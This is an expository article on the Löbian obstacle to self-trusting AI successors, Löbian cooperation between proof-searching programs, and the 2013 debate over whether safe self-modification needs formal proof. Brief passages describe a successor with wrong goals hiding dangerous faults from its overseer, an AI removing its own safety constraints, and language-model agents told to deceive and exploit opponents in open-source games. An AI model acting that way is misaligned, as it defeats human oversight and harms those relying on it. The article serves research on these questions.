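Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer two repairs. One starts from an endless series of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each theory consists of PA and axioms stating that whatever the next theory proves is true. An agent that uses T₀ can approve a child that uses T₁, which can approve a grandchild that uses T₂. None of the theories has an axiom about its own soundness.

The definition works, although it looks circular because each theory refers to a later one. Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* describes a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Fallenstein, that exactly one series of theories fits a definition of this kind. However, the theories are inconsistent. They all have the same form, so raising each index by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ can prove this, so it can prove that if T₀ contained a contradiction, T₁ would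 too. T₀ also has the axiom that T₁ proves only truths. It therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.

The repair is to add a condition to each set of axioms. The axioms of Tₙ now state only that if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. If ZF is consistent, every number meets this condition. PA can confirm this for any given number by calculation, so each theory can still prove the next one sound. But PA can't prove that *all* numbers meet the condition, because that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent. Without that general claim, T₀ can no longer raise the indices of its proofs and prove its own consistency.

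To see that T₀ is consistent, suppose it proves a contradiction. Then the proof uses a false axiom, which can only be one stating that a particular sentence is true if T₁ proves it. So the guard on this axiom holds, and T₁ proves something false. That proof in turn must use a false axiom about T₂, whose guard also holds, and so on without end. All the guards would then hold, which means that ZF would be consistent. A system only slightly stronger than PA can formalize this reasoning. If T₀ did prove a contradiction, that system could verify the proof and so prove that ZF is consistent. But it is too weak to do that, so T₀ is consistent.

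So an agent can approve an endless line of successors whose systems all prove PA sound. Unfortunately, T₀ also proves that ZF is inconsistent.

To see why, suppose a line of agents uses the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later one will. By the reasoning of the procrastination paradox, T₀ proves that some agent presses it. But PA proves that an agent whose guard holds always leaves the button to a later agent. So T₀ also proves that some agent's guard fails, meaning that some number codes a contradiction in ZF.

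If ZF is consistent, this is false, and so is the claim that someone will press the button. Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the theories in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's series are consistent but unsound. Even without the guard, in any endless series where each theory proves the next one right about everything, the same line of agents never presses the button, while the theories prove that someone does.

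The guard can't be about PA instead of ZF, even though an agent might be better off with a less drastic false theorem. T₀ would then prove PA inconsistent, but it also proves PA sound, so it would contradict itself.

### The unknown number k

The other repair, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. It adds a symbol k to the language. The symbol stands for a whole number, but no axiom says which one. The theory, Tₖ, then has axioms of this form:

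*If k is greater than 0 and Tₖ proves a statement about k, then the statement is true of k − 1.*

For a statement that doesn't mention k, this is □C → C with the extra condition that k is greater than 0. Tₖ can't prove this condition, so it doesn't prove itself sound.

Suppose an agent that reasons in Tₖ takes an action only after proving that nothing will go wrong for k steps. It considers spending one step on building a child with the same theory and the same rule. If k is 0, there is nothing to prove. If k is greater than 0, the child will act only on a proof in Tₖ that nothing will go wrong for k steps, and by the axiom, nothing will go wrong for k − 1 steps. Adding the step spent building the child makes k steps, so the parent has proved what its rule requires. The child can approve a grandchild by the same argument.

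The theory is consistent if the axioms it starts from are true of the ordinary whole numbers. When k is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, because their condition fails. Suppose that all the axioms are true when k is some number n. Then everything Tₖ proves is true when k is n, which is what the new axioms require when k is n + 1. So all the axioms are true for every value of k. Someone reasoning from outside the system can therefore set k to a thousand steps, or a trillion, and conclude that nothing will go wrong for that long.

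The agent can't take this outside view. Everything it proves about its future comes with an unknown limit, and it doesn't know that the limit is greater than zero. It's hard to say what k would refer to in the agent's picture of the world, or what it would mean for a rational agent to believe Tₖ. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff don't propose Tₖ as a system of beliefs for a real agent. They don't propose the guarded tower either, since nobody wants an AI that is convinced that ordinary set theory is contradictory. The repairs are technical results showing that Löb's theorem doesn't by itself stop an agent from approving an endless line of successors that are as strong as some fixed standard.

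At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found an endless series of sound theories. Fallenstein and Soares explain that each theory proves the next one correct only for claims of the form "for every number m, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. "The AI does not destroy the world in the first m steps, for any m" has this form if the world is computable. "Someone will press the button eventually" doesn't, because no finite number of checks could show that it is false. So an agent that uses these theories can approve successors indefinitely without having a reason to put off pressing the button.

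Many goals lack the required form, but some of these can be restated in it. If later rewards count for less and less, so that their total is limited, one can compare two plans at every pair of cut-off dates. The new plan's score is what it earns up to its cut-off plus the most it could earn afterwards. The default plan's score is only what it earns up to its own cut-off. If the new plan's score is at least as high for every pair of dates, the new plan is at least as good overall, and a computer can check each pair.

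A theorem about 2-consistency, a stronger property than consistency, limits how far this result can be strengthened. No computer program can list an endless series of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) start from this theorem in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. It doesn't affect Fallenstein and Christiano's theories, which only have to prove one another consistent.

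Later work has tried to avoid the problem by changing the agent instead of the logic. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility and don't need proofs.

### The Gödel machine

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, a design from outside MIRI. Schmidhuber (2005) describes it as a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof searcher, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code and the utility it tries to maximise. He argues that its rewrites are globally optimal, subject to Gödel's limits on what is provable. He says these limits "should not worry us" because humans can't do much either if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful.

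Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as a version of their own suggester-verifier agent whose default is to carry on as a Gödel machine. Suppose it considers switching to a slightly different way of searching for proofs while keeping the same axioms. It has to show that the new machine will do at least as well as the old one. The natural argument is that the new machine will also make only changes it has proved useful. But this helps only if what the new machine proves is true, and the old machine can't show that, because the two have the same axioms. It could switch to a machine with weaker axioms, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

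The default causes a further problem. Before the machine rewrites itself, it has to prove that the rewrite is better than carrying on as it is. But it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, it can find a proof in favour of any plan, including the best possible one if its suggester happens to propose it. So the machine can't rule out that carrying on would lead, by luck, to the best possible outcome, and therefore can't prove that anything else would be strictly better.

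Schmidhuber's remark about humans doesn't seem right for these cases, because humans can do something here that the machine can't. People who trust the machine's axioms would readily accept a new version with the same axioms and a slightly better search, using the argument that the machine can't use.

Still, Fallenstein and Soares's argument about the default is informal, and it assumes that the machine can't work out what its own suggester will propose, though in a particular case it might be able to. Whether some Gödel machine would ever improve itself even once is a hard mathematical question, and the failure of the natural argument doesn't settle it.

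## Löbian cooperation: how the same theorem lets programs agree

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. With the payoffs that Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses, the game looks like this, with player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
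|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating and lowers the other player's score by two. The standard advice for a game played only once is therefore to defect. Two players who follow it get 1 point each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Suppose the players are programs, and each reads the other's source code before choosing. A program can then make its cooperation conditional on the other's. The crudest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to another program, because the other player's CliqueBot would then defect. Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of stability "program equilibrium" in 2004. But CliqueBot's cooperation is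 very brittle, because, as Critch points out, adding a comment to one program's code makes both defect. If the programs instead run each other's code to see what it does, each will simulate the other simulating it, without end.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that look for proofs instead. Their basic example, FairBot, searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

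### FairBot against FairBot

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though they seem bound to defect, since each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither is programmed to go first. Neither Critch nor any of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the answer right at first.

Let A be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves A, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so A will be true. PA can prove this implication, □A → A, from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves A, so each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev found this argument first, in an unpublished draft.

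The deadlock argument wrongly assumes that a proof about the other program must follow that program's search to its end. The Löbian proof uses only what the code does *if* a proof exists. Because FairBot cooperates exactly when A is provable, A is Henkin's sentence "I am provable" written as a program.

The argument so far relies on the two programs being the same, but it doesn't have to. Take two FairBots with different code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". PA then proves each of the following:

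1. □A → B and □B → A, from the two programs' code.
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

So FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and use different axioms. One FairBot could search for proofs in Solovay's PA*, which proves that PA is inconsistent, while the other uses PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent (PA + Con). These systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, so a proof of A ∧ B in PA would satisfy both searches. PA can prove this, which is all that line 3 requires.

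However, a FairBot that uses PA* can be exploited. Barasz and colleagues mostly work in an idealised setting where agents are arithmetical formulas and proofs can be any length. In that setting, an opponent could be designed to cooperate only if PA is inconsistent. PA* proves that this opponent will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates with it and gets 0.

### Wanting □C → C and building it in

The parent agent in the previous section also needed statements of the form □C → C, but couldn't have them because of Löb's theorem. C was the claim that some action leads to the goal. A proof of C doesn't make C true, so the parent could only have justified □C → C by trusting its own proof system.

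For FairBot, C is a statement about what FairBot itself will do, and finding a proof of C makes FairBot do it. PA can therefore prove □C → C from the code alone, without assuming that PA is sound. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of C without further assumptions, so the theorem that blocked the parent helps the FairBots.

Demski draws the same contrast in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025). The theorem limits self-trust, but one can also use it to establish a desirable statement by arranging for belief in that statement to make it true.

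This method works whether or not the statement is desirable. The previous section's rule, that an action is acceptable if T proves it acceptable, works the same way and approves every action. A commenter on Demski's post uses the term "harmful fatalism" for bringing about a bad outcome because one believes in it.

### DefectBot, CooperateBot and PrudentBot

DefectBot always defects, and PA proves that it does. If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against DefectBot. More generally, if PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable. FairBot doesn't check that PA is sound, so whoever enters it in the game has to be confident of that.

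FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and so it gets 2 where it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues argue that this seems decent because we think of CooperateBot as a person. They compare it to a cold virus that could have mutated into something worse but didn't. The virus "cooperated" in a sense, but nobody who caught it would feel obliged to return the favour by going out and infecting friends instead of staying at home.

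Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA + Con proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot pass, which leaves only the first test, and cooperation follows by the same circular argument as for two FairBots.

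The second test needs the stronger system because of Gödel's theorem. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires showing that PA is consistent, which PA can't do but PA + Con can. The same is true of PrudentBot's own defection against DefectBot. If the second test used PA, PrudentBot would fail it and defect against its own copy.

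The row player's payoffs in matches between the four programs are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All four are "modal agents". A modal agent's choice depends only on which statements are provable about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler modal agents. Each modal agent has a formula in provability logic that describes it, and the formulas of any two determine how they act towards each other. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that works out the results. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because its choice depends on the text of its opponent's code rather than on what the code does.

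PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts towards some third party, though the choice of DefectBot seems arbitrary. Suppose a modal agent checks only how its opponent acts towards the agent itself, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent's checks therefore can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it has to cooperate with both.

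No program, including PrudentBot, does best against every opponent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets a payoff of 2 against it, while PrudentBot gets 1.

### Programs that stop searching

A program that searches through all possible proofs never finishes if there is no proof to find, so it never defects. Critch therefore limits FairBot to proofs of at most k characters, and it defects if it finds none.

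This brings back the worry about deadlock, because a proof about a program that searches through proofs of up to k characters might itself need more than k characters. But the Löbian proof only has to mention the number k, not go through the search, and writing k in binary takes about log k digits. Raising the limit therefore makes the proof only slightly longer, so for large enough k the proof fits.

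Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem makes this precise. Write □ₙX for "X has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. If the system proves

*for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),*

where f(k) is the limit on proof length, then there is some threshold above which it proves p(k) for every k. The limit has to grow fast enough. The proof of the theorem uses necessitation, and proving that a proof exists may take more characters than the proof itself. Critch expects the increase to be roughly proportional in a well-designed system, in which case f(k) only has to outgrow log k. For two identical FairBots, p(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy" and f(k) is k, which is ample.

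He extends the result to pairs of different programs with different limits. Each program has to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code. The theorem doesn't establish how large the limits must be, and it guarantees only that a proof exists, not that a program could find it in a reasonable time. Barasz and colleagues accept that the computations might be intractably long.

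Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove again that bounded FairBots cooperate with each other, this time for one fully specified proof system, and formalise their framework in the proof-checking language Lean 4. They also settle a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell's 2022 paper raised about CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. In the 2026 paper's proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, and swapping them in FairBot's code gives CupodBot's code. FairBot and CupodBot must therefore choose opposite actions when they meet. Since FairBot is unexploitable, it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

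Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems more generous than FairBot because it cooperates by default. Swapping cooperation and defection in the proof that two FairBots cooperate gives a proof that two CupodBots defect. The outcome depends on which action a proof triggers, and for CupodBot the self-fulfilling proof is a proof of defection.

### Payor's lemma

The Löbian argument shows that FairBots cooperate, but most of the work happens inside Löb's theorem, with its artificial sentence L. In 2023, Critch published a different route in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, using a lemma by James Payor:

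*If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.*

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch lets x be "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls a group trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it really will. Here "verify" means "prove". The whole proof takes six steps:

| Step | PA proves | In words | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. | Ordinary logic |
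| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. | Step 1, necessitation and distribution |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | If it is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. | Hypothesis of the lemma |
| 4 | □x → x | The group is trustworthy. | Steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | It is verifiably trustworthy. | Step 4 and necessitation |
| 6 | x | It cooperates. | Steps 5 and 3 |

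The proof doesn't need provable necessitation or a specially constructed sentence. Critch counts about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that proves Löb's theorem first. The programs are still self-referential, because they base their decisions on proofs about what they will all do.

The lemma applies to a group in which each member cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy. Critch states this for three programs, each of which may use its own extension of PA, with □ meaning that all three systems have a proof. Together, the programs' rules give step 3, and the lemma then implies that all three cooperate.

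This explains cooperation better than Löb's theorem does, because each line is something a member of the group might want to know. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* likens it to an assurance contract, where people promise money to a project if enough others do the same. In the comments on Critch's post, Payor says he wants programs to cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it. He says the Löbian proof is a poor model of this.

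The lemma adds a proof that is easier to understand, but it doesn't make cooperation possible under weaker conditions, at least when □ means provability in PA. Step 2 shows that □x implies □(□x → x), and Löb's theorem, stated inside PA, gives the converse. So "x follows from □x" and "x follows from □(□x → x)" are equivalent conditions.

Löb's theorem also helps answer an objection. In a two-player version, program A cooperates if it proves "if A provably cooperates, then B cooperates". A conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so A could seemingly satisfy this rule by proving that it does *not* provably cooperate, and then cooperate for a reason unrelated to B. Payor replies that by Löb's theorem A can't prove this. A system that proves it can't prove some statement thereby proves its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

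*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a closely related program called CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This condition omits the word "provably". Two copies of CIMCIC also cooperate with each other.

### What real agents would need

Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They consider the perfectly reliable exchange of source code their least realistic assumption. A player that shows its opponent FairBot's code but runs DefectBot gets a payoff of 3.

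Duclaux and colleagues consider games in which both players can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever action they like. They prove that the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are then those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a program without seeing its code does not rule out such replacements, because a program can behave well in the tests and differently elsewhere. Partial information can still be enough for cooperation if it reveals how the opponent will act. In their simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation.

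Programs also need compatible standards of proof. FairBots can cooperate despite some differences, as the PA* example showed, but PrudentBot stops cooperating with its copy if its second test uses PA instead of PA + Con. Demski considers this kind of fragility a serious practical problem, especially for more general decision procedures based on Löb's theorem. If an agent is confident that two proof systems are both sound, it shouldn't matter much which one it uses, yet the choice can decide whether two agents cooperate. He adds that the Löbian method doesn't work well for agents that are only fairly sure of things.

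### Language models as players

Language models can read and write code, so researchers have begun to use them in games of this kind. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes that models act as approximate interpreters of one another's policies, which would make formal proof unnecessary.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They asked models to predict, from the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84.2% when they scrambled every identifier. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

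They then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each match had ten "meta-rounds". In each one, each agent wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the base game. Programs could read each other's code during play, and each agent saw its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers ran every match ten times, both for the Prisoner's Dilemma and for the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

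All three kinds of agent generally did best when paired with a cooperative one. The other two kinds exploited the cooperative agents, but only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

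The programs read their opponents' code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. None of this was Löbian cooperation. Tit-for-tat relies on the game being repeated, whereas FairBot is designed for a one-shot game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't include formal verification in the experiment, and they leave open whether code written by language models could pass it.

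## Is the obstacle an artifact? The argument premise by premise

The parent agent runs into the obstacle because it acts only on proofs. Hardly anyone expects a real AI to work like that, so it is tempting to call the obstacle an artifact of the way MIRI's researchers chose to model agents. People who call it that may be claiming any of these:

- Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that don't rely on proof.
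- Some other way of modelling agents removes the difficulty, so that an agent can have good grounds for approving a successor as capable as itself.
- Without proof, no question remains about whether an agent should trust itself or its successors.

The theorem is about provability, so it almost trivially doesn't apply to agents that don't rely on proof. But such an agent can still have no good grounds for trusting its successor. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they add that he gave no result showing that such agents tile.

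The claim that no question remains is too strong. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that an AI able to improve itself has reason to fear more capable systems, including improved versions of itself. Most of his arguments are the familiar ones for why people should fear advanced AI, applied to an AI considering an upgrade. He allows for exceptions, such as an AI that can't recognise the risk or one that has already solved the alignment problem. None of this involves Löb's theorem, because the worry is that the successor will have different goals, which could happen even if everything it proves is true.

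Demski's *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to work on tiling, also raises the question without assuming proof-based agents. It treats an architecture as "no good" if an AI built on it would choose to rewrite itself into something that no longer fits it. Such an AI might remove its own safety constraints when it got the chance.

That leaves the claim that another model removes the difficulty. To judge how much hangs on it, it helps to ask why anyone thought a real AI would resemble the proof-based agent at all. MIRI's case comes down to four premises:

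1. A self-improving AI makes very many changes to itself and needs extreme confidence in each.
2. Only something like formal proof gives that much confidence.
3. The parent can't foresee the child's actions, so it has to trust the child's reasoning in general.
4. The child reasons at least as strongly as the parent.

Critics attacked all four in 2013, in two online discussions. The first was under *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a post by MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser about why some ideas took so long to appear. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student who had worked on software verification, objected there that MIRI hadn't thought concretely enough about the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein and Christiano replied. The other discussion followed Yudkowsky's announcement of the tiling paper.

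### A billion changes

Suppose an AI changes itself a billion times, and each change independently has the same probability p of corrupting its goals. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − p)^1,000,000,000 ≈ e^(−1,000,000,000 × p).

For this to be 99%, p has to be about one in a hundred billion, the figure Fallenstein gave. If p is one in a billion, the AI has only a 37% chance of keeping its goals, and if p is one in a million, it has practically no chance.

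The calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If they aren't, a limit of one in a hundred billion per change is still low enough, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 1%. But the limit may be much stricter than necessary. Suppose every change relies on the same assumption, which has a 1% chance of being false, and nothing else can go wrong. Then each change has a 1% chance of being bad, a billion times the supposed limit, yet the AI still has a 99% chance of getting through all the changes.

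Steinhardt had something like this in mind when he said he would reach first for a martingale, not mathematical logic. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's holdings in a fair game. A gambler who starts such a game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of reaching $100, however long she plays. Suppose a designer can define a danger score that is never negative, reaches 1 if the AI's goals go wrong, and is never expected to rise with the next change. If the score starts at 0.01, the chance of failure is likewise at most 1% over any number of changes, even if every change involves some randomness.

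In MIRI's interview, Fallenstein accepts that the one-in-a-hundred-billion limit is "not really necessary" and that martingales permit slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but she replies that most of the changes would still have to be extremely safe. The arithmetic supports her, because the total risk is the sum of each change's chance of being the *first* to fail. If a billion such chances add up to 1%, their average is one in a hundred billion, whether or not the failures are independent. In the example with the shared assumption, any failure comes at the first change, and the rest add no risk. So Steinhardt's objection shows that an AI might meet the standard with a single argument that covers all the changes, but it doesn't lower the standard.

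The number of changes is also open to doubt. In a later essay on Arbital, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano argues that talk of "billions" is misleading and that "tens" would be closer even in the most extreme case. Until AI does most of the work of designing AI, he says, bugs aren't catastrophic. After that, a few large improvements make the earlier work obsolete, since ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by more than 13. An AI can save up small changes and install them together, and Christiano estimates that waiting until they add up to a 30% gain would slow progress by less than a quarter.

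With 50 changes instead of a billion, each could have a one-in-5,000 chance of failure, which ordinary engineering can sometimes establish. One might object that counting a million edits as one change doesn't make them safer. Christiano answers that normal software also consists of many small parts, and that related parts tend to fail together.

The calculation also assumes that every mistake is final. Christiano points out that earlier versions of an AI can watch their successors work, listen to their arguments and check what they produce. A bug would go unnoticed only if it changed what the new version is trying to achieve while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended. He thinks this specific kind of bug is much easier to avoid than bugs in general.

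Suppose there are 50 changes, each has a 1% chance of going wrong, and the overseer misses one bad change in a hundred. The total risk is then about 0.5%. This figure holds only if the overseer is as likely to notice a dangerous fault as a harmless one, and a clever successor with the wrong goals would have a motive to hide the dangerous ones. Fallenstein similarly would let an AI rely on experience when it rewrites its image-processing code, where it can recover from a mistake, but probably not when it rewrites the code that checks whether later versions keep its goals.

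Commenting on Yudkowsky's announcement, the mathematician Jonah Sinick asked why an AI would need billions of changes when people don't. He said that people change themselves in small ways all the time, and that determined people can keep their goals fairly stable. Yudkowsky replied that people don't make billions of changes in sequence, so they don't show that human-quality reasoning is good enough for doing so. By self-modification he meant deliberately editing one's own low-level algorithms, which excludes changing one's diet to think better. His reply answers the suggestion that human experience shows self-modification to be safe, but not Sinick's question, because an AI that can edit itself easily need not do so a billion times.

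### Whether only proof will do

Steinhardt's best-known example was people, who predict their own behaviour and one another's without formal proofs. He had not yet seen an argument for why AIs should be different. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into Löb's theorem, but objected that it isn't reliable enough.

She asked him to imagine a computer copy of his own brain that tries to become superintelligent by making billions of mostly small changes to itself while keeping its values. She expected the copy to break down or end up with very different values, unless it thought hard about how much confidence each change required, realised it couldn't get that much, and stopped well short of a billion changes. The only solution she knew of, for the copy as for an AI, was formal proof.

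Steinhardt didn't think this described their disagreement well. Fallenstein then guessed that he expected some kind of reasoning to be more like human reasoning than formal logic, yet safe enough for a self-modifying AI. He replied, with some hedges, that this was essentially right and probably their main point of disagreement. Fallenstein thought such reasoning possible but not very likely, and she doubted that AI researchers would find it automatically. Neither had much evidence. Her thought experiment also depends on the billion changes. If Christiano is right that there would be only tens, the copy might manage with careful human reasoning and plenty of testing.

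Proof doesn't provide certainty either. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives examples from cryptography. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption scheme was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the scheme was much easier to break if an attacker could trick a user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's proof was correct, but its definition of security left out this kind of attack. In 2007, cryptographers published a "provably secure" digital signature whose four-page proof contained a mistake, and two years later others showed that the signature was easy to break.

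Gwern concludes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that the unreliability of proofs limits how confident anyone can be in any belief. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the designers have misdescribed what they want, no proof can bring the total risk below that.

The premise can survive this problem. Proof can't reduce the real risk of a change to one in a hundred billion if the designers may have specified the wrong thing, but it can keep errors from accumulating. A mistaken specification is the same mistake for all billion changes, so it adds its risk once. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in a 2005 message that MIRI quotes, writing that if a formal system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. In the announcement he said that the purpose of something like proof was to avoid a significant new, independent risk at every self-modification,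 not to feel absolutely safe.

Put this way, the premise is more plausible, but proof isn't the only option, because Steinhardt's danger score would also keep the risks from accumulating. A commenter on the announcement similarly objected that some statistical methods can show that the probability of a failure is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Fallenstein questioned what such methods could apply to, asking how they would help establish that a distant descendant of today's AI, with whole solar systems of computers to run on, would avoid running simulations that happen to contain suffering beings. Nobody can test this in advance. A martingale wouldn't avoid the problem, because someone would still have to show that the danger score isn't expected to rise when the next version has a design nobody has thought of yet.

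Muehlhauser went further than any of this supports. He wrote of friendly AI, "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." His article gives good reasons to think that proof helps, but no argument that every approach without it must fail. He didn't expect anyone to verify a whole AI, and suggested that proofs might cover only the top layer of control. Fallenstein was more ambitious. She expected an AI to prove theorems about all of its own components, though not about outside objects such as chairs. These theorems would describe how the AI behaves on an ideal computer, and the AI would use probabilities and error correction to deal with the real one. When Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly, she answered that future AIs would be smarter than people and wouldn't get bored writing out long chains of small lemmas.

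Some researchers still believe that AI safety needs proof, though MIRI's work on the obstacle has ended. *Provably safe systems* (2023) criticises researchers who seem resigned to treating advanced AI as a black box, and proposes turning what researchers learn about its internals into formal descriptions that people can reason about. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, written for the British research agency ARIA, Dalrymple (2023) calls mathematical proof a "critical but underexplored foundation" for verifying AI.

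One can share this belief without ever encountering Löb's theorem. Suppose that people choose a proof checker, and the AI has to satisfy it and isn't allowed to replace it. The checker then doesn't need to prove its own soundness, because people trust it for their own reasons, as mathematicians trust PA. The obstacle arises only when the AI itself has to trust the checker.

### Whether the parent can foresee the child

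Steinhardt also appealed to program analysis, the study of how to prove facts about what software will do. No general method can settle every such question about every program, but programmers still verify useful properties of particular programs. He argued that a self-improving AI chooses its successor, so it can choose one that is easy to verify.

In his example, a program has a routine for choosing actions and considers replacing it with a new one. It tries to prove that, after some finite time, the new version will always have achieved more than the old one would have. This is very hard for an arbitrary routine. But the program can divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of classes, and record that one class can lead to another whenever some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. The resulting map includes every transition that happens, though it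 may also include some that never do. So if no route on the map leads to a bad outcome, the new routine is safe, and a computer can check the whole map because it is finite.

This directly challenges the third premise. The parent has worked out enough about what the child will do that it never has to infer "this action is good" from "the child proved that this action is good". Steinhardt admitted that the method might look weak, but said that similar techniques had been extraordinarily successful with fairly complex systems.

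Fallenstein replied that Steinhardt had misunderstood which problem MIRI was working on. The Löbian obstacle concerns one particular argument, that a child is safe because it acts only on proofs of safety, rather than whether a method can decide every case. Steinhardt had suggested, as an alternative to his finite map, that each modification should come with a proof that it is safe, and Fallenstein pointed out that this was exactly where MIRI had started. She added that he presumably thought such an AI would be safe because a modification with a proof of safety is in fact safe. The AI couldn't use the same reasoning about itself that he was willing to use about it.

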